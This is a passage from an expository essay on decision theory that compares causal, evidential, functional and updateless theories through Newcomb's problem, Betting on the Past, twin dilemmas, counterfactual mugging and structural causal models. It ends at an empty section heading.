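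The conflict is weaker than Price suggests, because Lewis's formula uses the agent's overall probability of heads, which depends on how likely the agent is to bet. If the coin is fair when nobody bets, an agent that is more than about 34% likely to bet should choose tails even under CDT. The agent should be nearly certain that it will bet, because the bet offers free money.

Price's other version avoids this weakness. A coin tossed at midnight decides whether the opaque box in Newcomb's problem contains the million, and the informant reveals that the coin nearly always favours one-boxers. The toss appears to be causally independent of the choice, so CDT recommends two-boxing, but the evidence supports one-boxing.

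Price responds by reconsidering what causation is. Ned Hall had proposed treating chance as an expert whose judgements about evidence define what one should believe, and Price treats causation in the same way. On his account, an outcome depends causally on an act when an expert deliberator would treat the act as evidence for the outcome. One-boxing then counts as influencing the coin, and CDT and EDT both recommend it. For medical cases such as the smoking gene, Price uses a version of the tickle defence, on which smoking is not evidence of the gene from the smoker's own point of view. In *"Click!" Bait for Causalists*, Price and Liu (2018) also argue that causal decision theorists face a dilemma if the causal facts in an apparent Newcomb problem might not be what they seem.

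In Fallen Door, this proposal seems to imply that kicking your door helps cause the burglar's die to pick another house. An SCM could include an arrow from the kick to the die, but most people would take this implication as a reason to reject the definition. Price thinks that readers who prefer to keep the ordinary notion of causation should still follow the evidence when evidential and causal reasoning favor different acts, as EDT recommends.

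### Foreknowledge without a new rule

Gallow thinks that causal decision theorists need neither a new rule nor a new view of causation. He defines foreknowledge as knowledge of future events that is caused by those events, and argues that it raises no new problems for CDT. In his main example, Santa has given a toy to either you or your sister and a lump of coal to the other. You can put a decorative sticker on your own gift or on your sister's, and an oracle says that the gift you choose will contain the toy. Under Hitchcock's rule, it is certain that you get the toy if you put the sticker on your own gift and that you don't if you put it on hers, whereas CDT ranks the two choices equally.

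Gallow admits that putting the sticker on your own gift is tempting, but he attributes the temptation to confusing control over what you believe with control over what is in the box. If your sister had to pay $90 to put the sticker on her gift, and you could see inside both gifts, you would see that she was wasting the money whichever gift held the toy. Likewise, in Fallen Door, a neighbour who already knew the result of the burglar's roll would see no point in your kick.

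He also has a good counterexample to Stern's rule. You may take $1 or $100, and the oracle tells you that in ten minutes you will be $100 richer. If we fix that result by intervention and then set your act to taking the $1, you still end up $100 richer, so the rule permits you to take the $1. The news implies that you will take the $100, and on the SCM counterfactual, if you took the $1 instead, you would get $1. If you find yourself reaching for the $1 anyway, Gallow advises doubting the oracle. When an agent is choosing, it should not hold fixed any knowledge that depends on what it will choose, which also matters for predictions that it sees in advance.

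This answers the complaint about the standing door. You know that the door will be down, but not that it will be down *whatever you do*. If you are going to kick it, it would probably stay standing without the kick.

CDT needs the right counterfactuals. A version that always uses a fair coin's 50% chance can recommend a bet on heads even after the oracle has said the coin will land tails. Gallow avoids this by requiring that anything causally independent of the act stay fixed. He also requires that doing what you actually do would lead to what actually happens. An SCM in which the coin has its own exogenous variable meets both requirements automatically, the second by consistency.

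CDT's advice can still depend on what you expect to do. In the second lung test, it recommends the opposite of whatever you expect. If you are sure that you won't smoke, you must have the gene, and smoking would add nothing to your 10% risk. If you are sure that you will smoke, you probably don't have it, and abstaining would cut your risk from 46% to 1%. Gallow regards this as a real defect but an old one. Gibbard and Harper described a man who must choose between Aleppo and Damascus, knowing that Death has predicted which city he will choose and is waiting there. Once he settles on one city, CDT recommends the other.

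Lewis's case of the armour, in which a man already knows that he will survive the battle, has the reverse pattern. In Gallow's version, the chance of surviving is 90% with armour and 10% without, the man's life is worth 10 to him, and the savings he would spend on armour are worth 1. Hitchcock's and Stern's rules both tell him to keep his money, since he survives either way. Under CDT, with c for his probability of buying the armour:

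- Buying is worth 10c + 9(1 − c) = 9 + c.
- Not buying is worth 2c + 11(1 − c) = 11 − 9c.

CDT therefore recommends buying the armour if he is more than 20% likely to buy it, and keeping the money otherwise. The armour probably saved anyone who bought it and survived, whereas anyone who survived without it was right to keep his money.

These figures assume that surviving with armour is no evidence about whether he would have survived without it. Suppose instead that armour never kills anyone who would have lived without it. Then anyone who survives without armour would also have survived with it, and anyone who survives with armour would have had a 1/9 chance of surviving without it. Buying is now worth 10 whatever he expects, and the threshold falls from 20% to about 11%. As with the two treatment models, no experiment could show which threshold is right.

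## What a counterfactual choice holds fixed under determinism

An agent that cannot foresee the future may still believe that the past and the laws of nature already settle what it will do. If they do, a different act would have required a different past or a broken law. McNamara points out in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* that this causes trouble for the classic version of CDT, which relies on counterfactuals.

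The running Newcomb model is deterministic in this sense, because each context fixes the act. Take an agent whose disposition R is two-box and whose predictor makes no error (E = 0). It takes both boxes and finds $1,000. We can suppose in at least three ways that it took one box instead:

| Supposition | R | E | Forecast | Broken equation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A to one-box | two-box | 0 | two-box | A := R | $0 |
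| Change R only | one-box | 0 | one-box | None | $1,000,000 |
| Change both R and E | one-box | 1 | two-box | None | $0 |

If only R changes, the predictor is still right and the box is full. If E changes too, the predictor mistakes a one-boxer for a two-boxer and leaves the box empty. So even someone who wants to keep every equation has to decide which parts of the context may change.

### Small miracles and different pasts

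Kment (2023) explains in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* that, for Lewis, the closest worlds in which an agent acts differently match ours until shortly before the act. A small "miracle", meaning a local violation of our laws, then brings the act about, and the laws hold again afterwards.

An intervention in an SCM closely resembles one of Lewis's miracles, since it keeps the background conditions and overrides one equation. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) quotes Pearl's claim that "principled minisurgeries" replace Lewis's elusive miracles. Surgery is better defined than a miracle because the modeller can point to the equation that changes. It is also easier to accept when the model leaves something out, because an outside cause could then override the equation without breaking any law of physics. If the context includes everything that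 could influence the act, no outside cause remains to override the equation.

Cian Dorr argued in 2016 for holding the laws fixed and letting the past differ, all the way back to the initial conditions of the universe. The differences could be microscopic. If the agent had taken one box, some particles would have been in slightly different places for billions of years, but the predictor might have seen nothing unusual and made the same forecast. Dorr's view therefore does not automatically favour one-boxing, and is compatible with either the middle or the last row of the table.

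Both accounts have strange implications. Gallow objects that on Lewis's view, a decision not to read a philosophy paper would have had profound implications for fundamental physics. On Dorr's view, the initial state of the universe would have been different if someone had made that decision, although it seems clear that what people read doesn't influence that state.

### Betting on the Past

Arif Ahmed turned this puzzle into an argument against CDT in *Causal Decision Theory and the Fixity of the Past* (2014). In Kment's version, an agent is certain of determinism and has to decide whether to raise its arm. Let P be the proposition that yesterday's state of the universe, combined with the actual laws, determines that the arm stays down. Both acts are bets on P:

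| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the arm | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| Keep it down | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

The agent has no influence over yesterday or the laws, and raising the arm pays $9 more in both columns. CDT therefore recommends raising it. If p is the agent's probability for P, the expected payoffs are:

- Raising the arm: 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1
- Keeping it down: p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

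With p at 0.5, CDT values raising the arm at $4.50 and keeping it down at −$4.50. But the agent loses $1 if it raises its arm, because P is then false, and wins $1 if it keeps the arm down, because P is then true. CDT therefore recommends a bet that is certain to lose over one that is certain to win, and Ahmed concludes that the theory "stands refuted".

An ordinary SCM for the bet leads to the same bad advice. In this model, the past determines both the act and the truth of P. Intervening on the act leaves P unchanged, so the value calculated for raising the arm includes a chance of winning $10. The model is much like Newcomb's problem with a predictor that never errs. In the running model, the predictor makes mistakes, so a two-boxer occasionally finds a full box, whereas nobody ever wins the $10 in the bet.

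On Dorr's account of counterfactuals, if the agent had raised its arm, the past would have been different and P would have been false, so CDT correctly recommends keeping the arm down. *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)* notes that this is the advice Ahmed wants, though Ahmed objects to a decision theory that relies on non-causal dependence.

Kment raises a more damaging objection by rewording the bet. The new proposition is that yesterday's *actual* state, combined with whatever laws hold, determines that the arm stays down. Dorr's counterfactuals hold the laws fixed, and "yesterday's actual state" refers to the same state whatever the agent does. The new proposition would therefore have the same truth value under either act, so CDT again recommends the losing bet.

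Bets on the laws cause a corresponding problem for Lewis. Suppose an agent cares only about speaking the truth, believes a deterministic theory, and has to say whether the theory is true. If the agent correctly says "yes", then on Lewis's account saying "no" would have required a miracle, so the theory would have been false and "no" would have been true as well. Kment proves that CDT with Lewis's counterfactuals never ranks "yes" above "no" here, however confident the agent is in the theory. Adam Elga, in *Confession of a causal decision theorist* (2022), observes that people attracted to CDT are under pressure to require both "yes" in this case and two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, and that many existing decision theories cannot do so.

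### Gallow's two models

Gallow wants to accept two claims about an agent in a deterministic world:

- If it had acted differently, no law would have been broken.
- If it had acted differently, the initial conditions would have been the same.

If we accept that the laws would have been the same had the agent acted differently, and that the initial conditions would have been the same had the agent acted differently, we would normally conclude that both would have been the same. But the actual laws and initial conditions together lead to the actual act, so this is impossible. Gallow avoids the contradiction by denying that we may always combine two counterfactuals in this way.

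He derives each claim from structural equations. A causal counterfactual is true if a correct causal model yields it when we set the variable for the act and leave everything the act does not influence alone. A model is correct only if it meets three conditions:

- Its variables do not overlap, which requires at least that every combination of their values is possible.
- Its equations continue to hold in worlds not too different from ours in which the causes take other values.
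- It leaves out no influence among its own variables.

Overlap matters because it can lead a model to imply counterfactuals that don't seem true. For example, if a die lands on 5, a model that treats "high" and "odd" as separate causes of a prize would imply either that the die would still have been odd if it had not landed high, or that it would still have been high if it had not landed odd.

One correct causal model contains the act and the initial conditions. The act does not influence the initial conditions, so they stay the same when we set the act. Another correct model contains the act and a variable for whether any law is ever broken, and this variable also stays the same when we set the act. But no correct model contains all three variables, because under determinism the initial conditions and unbroken laws allow only one act.

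Gallow tests the idea on a choice between two bets, made by an agent who is certain that the laws are deterministic and never broken. If no law is ever broken, bet 1 pays $10 and bet 2 pays $1. Otherwise, bet 1 pays nothing and bet 2 pays $11. The agent should obviously take bet 1. On Lewis's account, however, somebody who takes bet 1 and gets $10 would have got $11 from bet 2, because switching would have required a miracle. Somebody who takes bet 2 and gets $1 would have got nothing from bet 1. CDT therefore recommends bet 2. A similar pair of bets, on initial conditions that the agent already knows, raises the same problem for Dorr's account. On Gallow's semantics, bet 1 would pay $10 and bet 2 would pay $1 in both cases, so CDT correctly recommends bet 1.

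Ahmed's original bet is harder for Gallow because the agent does not know whether P is true. If P is a fact about the past that would have been the same whatever the agent did, raising the arm still pays $9 more. Holding the past fixed gives the right answer for the bet on known initial conditions, but in Ahmed's bet it recommends raising the arm, which always loses.

The semantics also doesn't settle what to do about a single bet that no law is broken *and* the initial conditions are as the agent believes. Gallow doesn't regard this as a counterexample to CDT, because it is unclear whether the agent controls the combination. He borrows the example of a coin that you could have flipped but didn't. You don't control whether it fails to land heads, or whether it fails to land tails, but you do control whether it fails to land either way, since you can leave it in your pocket.

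The commentary *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* replies that an agent should not have to accept each of two deals separately and yet be unsure about one deal that amounts to both. It also objects that a loosely described law evades the ban on overlapping variables. Suppose the true law has a parameter that could be 0 or 1, and is in fact 1. If it is 1, the initial conditions lead to some historical event and to your not betting against it. If it is 0, they lead to a history without the event, in which you do bet. A model could include only the initial conditions and the fact that *some* law of this form holds. If we hold both fixed and set you to bet, the parameter must be 0, the event never happened, and you win. The theory seems to imply that you could have made money by betting against a known historical fact.

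### Ignoring outcomes that cannot happen

Some causal decision theorists, including Howard Sobel and James Joyce, reply that Betting on the Past is not a genuine decision, so CDT gives no bad advice about it. Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, answer that people in such cases can still need advice. In one of their examples, only one possible past leads to act 2, and it pays $100. Two possible pasts lead to act 1; one costs $100 and the other pays $200. Barbara is nearly certain that the actual past is the one that costs $100, and Ian is nearly certain that it is the one that pays $200. It seems clear that Barbara should do act 2 and Ian should do act 1, but the "no decision" reply leaves both without advice.

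Selective Causal Decision Theory adds a step to Lewis's formula. Before evaluating an act, the agent drops every dependency hypothesis under which that act would break a law. The agent then rescales the probabilities of the remaining hypotheses and calculates expected utility as usual. In Betting on the Past, raising the arm would break a law if P were true, so the agent evaluates that act only in the case where P is false. Raising the arm is therefore worth −$1, while keeping it down is worth $1.

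Sandgren and Williamson still recommend two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, because the contents of the box do not determine the act. In the running model, this depends on how finely we divide the hypotheses. With the usual two, "box full" and "box empty", no law excludes any combination of hypothesis and act, so the selective rule agrees with ordinary CDT. If we use the four contexts instead, R excludes one act in each, and the selective rule gives the same figures as EDT. Dividing the hypotheses this way did not change the figures under ordinary CDT.

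Sandgren and Williamson say that dependency hypotheses should include only the detail needed to specify how outcomes depend on acts. That rules out the four contexts, but it looks more like a convention than a reason to exclude them. An agent in the running model knows that its disposition excludes one of its acts, just as the agent in Ahmed's bet knows that the past excludes one.

They also leave open how sure an agent must be that an outcome would break a law before ignoring it. If the agent must be certain, a drop in confidence from 100% to 99% can reverse the advice. A lower threshold avoids that reversal but still requires a cut-off somewhere. Their third suggestion is that the agent should ignore any outcome it *knows* would break a law.

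Kment accepts a larger departure from CDT. An agent evaluating an act should keep every fact that it is certain its decision does not affect, and should assume that the act is compatible with all such facts. This also gives the right answer in Betting on the Past. Kment shows that the resulting theory is a mixture:

- U(a) = w × (the EDT value of a, if facts beyond the agent's influence determine whether it does a) + (1 − w) × (the CDT value of a, if they do not)

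Here w is the agent's probability that such facts determine whether it does a, given that they permit a. An agent that is certain of determinism should follow EDT, and so should take one box even if the predictor sometimes makes mistakes.

Even a small degree of belief in determinism is enough to make one-boxing worth more than two-boxing. Suppose an agent is 1% confident that the past determines its act, and the other probabilities match the running model either way. A past that determines the act permits one-boxing only half the time, so w is about 0.5%. One-boxing is then worth about $502,500 and two-boxing about $498,500.

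The rule has an implausible consequence outside Newcomb's problem. Cheryl's eating bananas is evidence of a migraine but does not cause one. Under the rule, if she became certain of determinism, she would have to stop eating them unless she had other evidence that made eating them uninformative about the migraine. It is hard to see why a belief about physics should change what she eats.

### Keeping the equations and changing the context

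Von Kügelgen and colleagues give backtracking counterfactuals a general definition in SCMs. Their method needs one addition to the model, a *backtracking conditional*, Pr_B(u* | u). For each actual context u, this gives the probability of each alternative context u*. One option is to make the probability proportional to e^(−d), where d is the distance between the two contexts, so that larger changes cost more. The calculation again has three steps:

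- Cross-world abduction: consider pairs of contexts, u and u*. Keep those in which u fits the evidence and u* leads to the supposed act, and rescale their probabilities.
- Marginalisation: add up the probabilities of the pairs that share the same u*.
- Prediction: solve the original equations in each u*.

Their example has the equations X := U_X, Y := X + U_Y and Z := X + Y + U_Z. We observe X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, so the background values are U_X = 1, U_Y = 1 and U_Z = −1. We want to know what Z would have been if Y had been 3. An intervention leaves X at 1 and gives Z = 1 + 3 − 1 = 3. If we backtrack, a change in the background values must have raised Y. Raising U_Y by 1 also gives Z = 3, but raising U_X by 1 makes X equal to 2 and Z equal to 4. When the two changes are equally easy, the most likely answer raises U_X and U_Y by 0.5 each, which gives Z = 3.5.

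For the two-boxer who found $1,000, a backtracking counterfactual in which they take one box requires R to change. If E stays at 0, they would have received $1,000,000. Under an intervention that makes them take one box, they would have received $0.

We can also let E change. Von Kügelgen and colleagues describe an earlier model by Lucas and Kemp in which each background variable keeps its value with some probability s, and otherwise takes a fresh value from its original distribution. If s is 0.9, the chance of an error in the alternative context is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, and the expected payoff is $999,000. If s is 0, what actually happened doesn't affect the expected payoff, which is the EDT figure of $990,000.

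Before acting, an agent has no such evidence about its disposition, so in Lucas and Kemp's model the alternative contexts have the same overall distribution as the actual ones. Supposing an act is therefore equivalent to conditioning on it, which gives the EDT figures for any s below 1.

### Which reading should guide a choice?

Cavalcanti (2009), in *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem*, credits Terence Horgan with arguing in 1981 that a backtracking reading leads to one-boxing. The running model has already shown this for Gibbard and Harper's formula. The argument depends on the premise that, whatever the agent did, the predictor would almost certainly have predicted it correctly.

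A two-boxer rejects this premise. According to Fourny's *Contingent free choice* (2019), one-boxers assume that the prediction would still have been *correct*, while two-boxers assume that it would have been *the same*. Fourny considers both positions equally rational and traces them to different definitions of free choice. The predictor's record covers only the acts that agents actually chose, so neither assumption follows from it.

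The way people ordinarily use counterfactuals gives some support to two-boxing. Von Kügelgen and colleagues cite experiments by Gerstenberg and others in which people mostly did not backtrack when asked about the effects of a supposed event, but were more likely to when asked what would have caused it. An agent deciding what to do is usually asking about effects. But this is evidence about how people understand questions, and people could be answering the wrong question when they choose.

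Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove a result that provides a better argument against backtracking. If two models give every variable the same value in every context, they have the same backtracking counterfactuals, even if their arrows point in different directions. Compare the running model, in which the forecast depends on R, with a version in which somebody watches the act and then fills the box, with the same 1% error rate. The values match in all four contexts, so the backtracking payoffs match too. But the models differ under intervention, because one-boxing would fill the box only in the version where somebody watches. Most people would want a decision theory to reflect that difference. Under a theory that used backtracking counterfactuals, Cheryl should also avoid bananas, whatever she thought about determinism.

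The best argument for backtracking comes from Ahmed's bet, where an agent that evaluates its acts by imagining interventions gives weight to a $10 prize it knows it cannot win. The argument is much weaker in Newcomb's problem with a fallible predictor, because some two-boxers do leave with $1,001,000. It would become strong again if the agent knew its own disposition, because that knowledge would rule out one of its two acts, just as the agent's knowledge in Ahmed's bet rules out winning the $10.

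## Intervening on a policy or algorithm instead of an act

A backtracking counterfactual starts from the act and works back to the disposition that would have produced it. We can get a similar result without backtracking by intervening on the disposition. In the running Newcomb model, we keep the equation A := R and set R to a constant, so the act and the forecast both follow from it. The expected payoff is then $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing.

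Setting A favours two-boxing by $1,000, and setting R favours one-boxing by $979,000. Both are ordinary interventions in the same model, so the better choice depends on which variable we set.

The figures for R equal the EDT figures because R has no causes in the model and completely determines the act. The two sets of figures differ when agents randomise. Neal imagines that half the participants take one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. The predictor knows which group each participant is in but cannot foresee the random numbers, so it predicts one-boxing for the first group and two-boxing for the second, and is right 80% of the time.

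| | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Condition on one-boxing | $800,000 |
| Condition on two-boxing | $201,000 |
| Set the act to one-boxing | $500,000 |
| Set the act to two-boxing | $501,000 |
| Set the probability of one-boxing to 0.8 | $1,000,200 |
| Set the probability of one-boxing to 0.2 | $800 |

The forecast depends on the probability that a participant has adopted, not on the act that the random number then selects. Neal points out that a participant who has adopted a probability of 0.8 can deduce that the box is full. Taking both boxes would then certainly yield $1,000 more, even though the box is full because the participant adopted that probability.

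### Decision rules as variables

MacDermott and colleagues make the disposition a standard part of the graph. They give each ordinary variable a second variable, its *mechanism*, which determines how the ordinary variable depends on its direct causes. The mechanism of the agent's decision is its *decision rule*. When there is only one decision, the decision rule is a policy, since it specifies what the agent does for each possible observation. In Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from the decision rule to the mechanism of the prediction, so the graph no longer needs a separate variable for the agent's predisposition.

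The difference between a rule and an act matters more when the agent observes something first. In *transparent Newcomb*, the agent can see into both boxes. The predictor puts the million in the second box if it forecasts that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. With a 1% error rate, the four possible policies have these expected payoffs:

| If the box is full | If the box is empty | Expected payoff |
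|---|---|---|
| One-box | Two-box | $990,010 |
| One-box | One-box | $990,000 |
| Two-box | Two-box | $11,000 |
| Two-box | One-box | $10,010 |

An agent that sees a full box chooses between a certain $1,000,000 and a certain $1,001,000, so EDT and CDT both recommend taking both boxes. But agents following either theory rarely see a full box, and they leave with $11,000 on average. MacDermott and colleagues note that either kind of agent would accept a binding commitment to the first policy if somebody offered it in advance.

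To get the $990,010, the agent must choose a policy instead of an act and also stop conditioning on what it sees. If it compares policies only across the cases where the box is full, the policies that two-box on a full box still pay $1,000 more. MacDermott and colleagues call a decision theory *updateless* if it makes both changes, and *updateful* if it chooses an act given its observations.

### Why a forecast must depend on the rule

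In some versions of transparent Newcomb, the predictor forecasts whether the agent will one-box, regardless of what the agent sees. An agent could adopt the rule "take one box if and only if the second box is empty." It would take both boxes if it saw the million and one box if it didn't, so every forecast would be wrong, and nobody could consistently stipulate that the predictor is 99% accurate.

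In an SCM, the forecast and the act would each depend on the other. With an infallible predictor, the contrary agent's equations would have no solution. An agent with the opposite rule, which one-boxes only when it sees a full box, would make either forecast correct, so its equations would have two solutions.

MacDermott and colleagues remove the loop by making the forecast depend on the agent's decision rule. The rule determines how the agent would respond to a full box but does not depend on what the agent sees, so any level of accuracy is compatible with any rule. They stress that the problem is not only causal. The statement that the predictor is right in 99% of cases, for both one-boxers and two-boxers, is false of the contrary agent even in a model without causal arrows, so EDT needs the same repair.

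### Twins and the six theories

The *twin prisoner's dilemma* raises a further question about what an intervention on a rule changes. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes an agent and a twin who reason the same way and choose in separate rooms. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. These are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with the twin's choice in place of the forecast.

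In MacDermott and colleagues' version, the twins are programs compiled from identical source code. If the agent thinks the code equally likely to lead to cooperation or defection, there are two ways to intervene:

- Change the agent's own compiled program. The twin's program stays as it was, so cooperating is worth $500,000 and defecting $501,000.
- Change what the code does wherever it runs. Cooperating is worth $1,000,000 and defecting $1,000.

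The first is a physical intervention on one program. The second changes the output of an algorithm, which is an abstract object, and with it everything that computes that output. MacDermott and colleagues call a model with variables for such abstract objects *logical-causal*.

They classify decision theories by two choices. A theory may condition, intervene in a physical model or intervene in a logical-causal one, and it may be updateful or updateless. This gives six theories:

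| Theory | Method | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Condition on the act and the observations | One-box | Two-box | Cooperate |
| CDT | Set the act in a physical model, given the observations | Two-box | Two-box | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | Set the act in a logical-causal model, given the observations | One-box | Two-box | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | Condition on the rule | One-box | One-box | Cooperate |
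| Updateless CDT | Set the rule in a physical model | One-box | One-box | Defect |
| FDT | Set the rule in a logical-causal model | One-box | One-box | Cooperate |

Updateless CDT one-boxes because the agent's rule physically influences the forecast. It defects against the twin because neither compiled program influences the other.

The twin doesn't have to be a perfect copy for cooperation to be the better choice. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, use payoffs of 2 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Let q be the probability that the opponent does the same as the agent. If q stays the same under the intervention, the expected payoff is 2q for cooperating and q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − 2q for defecting. Cooperation is better whenever q is above 75%.

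### Functional decision theory

Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent asks which output of its decision function would have the best results. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and an accurate predictor to two working calculators, which both give 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048 although neither influences the other. They say that two systems that compute the same function *subjunctively depend* on it. An accurate predictor has a model of the agent's function, so if the function's output were different, the forecast would be too.

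FDT does not treat every correlation this way. The lesion in the smoking lesion problem does not compute anything about the agent's decision, so FDT holds it fixed and recommends smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares support the distinction with a test that a causal decision theorist can accept. If a CDT agent could bind itself to take a single box before the forecast was made, it would do so, because the commitment would influence the forecast. It would reject a binding commitment to give up smoking, even one offered before the cancer develops.

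*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) argues that FDT avoids the counterexamples to both EDT and CDT. CDT gives unstable advice to a man who knows that Death has predicted which city he will choose. Under FDT, Death's prediction would match whatever the man's algorithm recommended, so he may as well stay where he is and avoid the journey.

Soares and Fallenstein's *evidential blackmail* shows how far FDT can differ from EDT. An AI system that trades shares faces a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who knows whether the scandal has happened and can predict the system perfectly, demands $100 million if exactly one of these is true:

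- There is no scandal, and the system will pay.
- There is a scandal, and the system will refuse.

Once the demand arrives, paying is proof that there is no scandal, so EDT compares losing $100 million by paying with losing $150 million by refusing, and recommends paying. But a system that pays will receive the demand whenever there is no scandal, so its expected loss is 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million. A system that refuses has an expected loss of only 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million, so FDT recommends refusing. CDT also recommends refusing, because paying has no influence on the scandal.

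### If the algorithm gave a different output

Functional decision theory (FDT) requires working out what would follow if the agent's algorithm gave an output that it does not give. For a deterministic algorithm with a fixed input, such an output is as impossible as 6,288 + 1,048 equaling something other than 7,336. Conditioning on it means dividing by its probability, which is zero, and assuming it in ordinary logic leads to a contradiction, from which everything follows.

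*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) shows how badly a naive approach can fail. An agent can take $5 or $10. It searches for a proof of what each act would lead to. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 pays more, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Let L be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets nothing."

- If L had a proof, the agent would find it and take the $5.
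- The first half of L would then be true. The second half would be true as well, because logic counts an "if" statement as true when its condition is false.
- So if L is provable, L is true, and the agent's proof system can establish this.
- By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if L is provable, then L is true" can also prove L.

Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5. More thinking does not correct the error, because the agent never takes the $10, which makes its belief about what would happen if it did vacuously true.

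An SCM avoids this mistake. If we replace the equation for the act with "take the $10", the equation for the payoff gives $10, whatever anyone can prove about the original equation. But somebody has to separate the agent from the rest of the world before writing down such a model, and an agent that is part of the world has no ready-made boundary. The model-builder also has to know what else computes the agent's function. Soares and Fallenstein have no general answer to how a theory would recognise the same algorithm in another programming language, or how it would decide how far to change the behaviour of somebody who has only a rough model of the agent.

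Kocurek argues in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that the problem is narrower than it looks. "The agent's algorithm" can refer to whichever algorithm the agent would have had. On that reading, a different output is possible because the agent could have had a different algorithm. This reading works for people, who rarely know their own algorithm. The problem remains for an artificial agent that knows its source code and is certain it would run the same code whatever the output.

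For that case, Kocurek lists several theories of *counterpossibles*, or counterfactuals about impossible suppositions. Some add impossible worlds to Lewis's similarity ordering, and others extend causal models to facts that could not have been otherwise. Kocurek argues that the problem is solvable, but leaves open which solution is best and how an agent should assign probabilities to counterpossibles.

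The lack of evidence may be a bigger obstacle than the logic. An experimenter could estimate the effects of physical decision rules by randomly assigning rules to agents before the predictor examines them. But MacDermott and colleagues point out that nobody can yet describe, even in principle, an experiment that would reveal the effects of changing an algorithm's output everywhere. They suggest updateless EDT as a substitute because it needs only statistics about agents with different rules and seems to disagree with FDT only in doubtful cases.

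Randomising acts would not supply the missing evidence. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone applying to be a security guard and an interviewer who is an excellent judge of character. If the applicant steals only on rare, random occasions, the interviewer may not foresee it, and the experiment may show that stealing is profitable. But the interviewer would recognise an applicant who steals as a matter of policy.

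### Counterfactual mugging

In *counterfactual mugging*, for which Demski and Garrabrant cite Nesov (2009), a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. The agent learns all of this after the coin has landed tails. We can write the case as an SCM in which the coin C is exogenous and R is the agent's rule for what to do on tails:

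| R | Payoff on heads | Payoff on tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The payoff on heads depends on what the agent would have done if the coin had landed tails, which is a potential outcome. Both results of the toss must therefore share one context, including the same R. If the agent's rule on heads were independent of its rule on tails, paying would cost $100 and earn nothing.

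An agent that follows abduction, action and prediction will refuse to pay. The coin landed tails, so abduction leaves only the tails column, where paying is worth −$100 even if we intervene on R. An updateless agent skips abduction and compares the averages, so it pays. The rule cannot affect the coin, whereas it can affect whether the box is full in transparent Newcomb. The agent's choice here therefore depends on whether it updates at all, not on whether it updates before or after intervening.

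The updateless verdict depends on the agent's probabilities before it saw anything. Paying is the better policy if the earlier probability of heads was above 1 in 101, so an agent that started out 99.5% sure of tails should refuse. Demski and Garrabrant add that the approach makes sense only if the earlier self could foresee every situation, but a realistic agent will meet possibilities it had never thought of.

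They also describe a card game with the same structure and no supernatural predictor. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob, who reasons well about Alice, then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob's payoff rewards him for stating his true belief.

If Alice has a low card, showing it costs her nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will infer that a hidden card is high, and she will lose $1 whenever she draws one. Her average loss is then 50 cents. If she never shows a card, p is always 1/2 and she always loses 25 cents. Under the better policy, she keeps a low card hidden even though showing it would save her 25 cents on that occasion.

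### A causal argument for one-boxing

A causal decision theorist may be able to one-box without logical counterfactuals. Spohn (2012), who had been a committed two-boxer for decades, argues for this in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*. He distinguishes an act from the *decision situation* that causes it, which consists of the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions, and adds this situation to the causal graph.

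Spohn's clearest example is Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers you $10,000 if a brain scanner shows at midnight that you intend to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make you ill for a few hours, and you keep the money whether or not you drink it. At noon you will have no reason to drink, so it seems you cannot sincerely form the intention. Spohn replies that being decided includes refusing to reconsider. A decision made before midnight causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking, and together these leave you better off.

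Spohn treats Newcomb's problem in the same way. If the decision situation influences the forecast, the agent should compare decisions by all their effects, including the million. A graph that omits the decision situation would need an arrow from the act to the forecast, which he interprets as a sign of a hidden common cause rather than backwards causation.

He does not extend this to every common cause. If a gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, he advises smoking. If the desire itself caused cancer by some route other than smoking, a rational person would try not to have it. Ellery Eells had drawn a graph in which an unknown factor influences both the decision and the forecast. In that graph, the agent's knowledge of its own decision situation removes the correlation between act and forecast, so two-boxing is right. They therefore disagree about whether the decision itself influences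 the forecast.

Spohn admits it is a weak point that many people first hear about the boxes only after the forecast. He suggests that a rational person was committed to one-boxing all along and discovers this by deliberating, much as people who have never considered the question already believe that there are no polar bears in Africa. Neal objects that people can reconsider an earlier view and reach a quite different conclusion. The objection seems right for most human participants. If deliberation after the forecast could still go either way, it is not the common cause that Spohn's argument needs. *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, a reply to Spohn, also arrives at one-boxing, but by adding non-causal knowledge to a causal model.

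### How much the predictor responds

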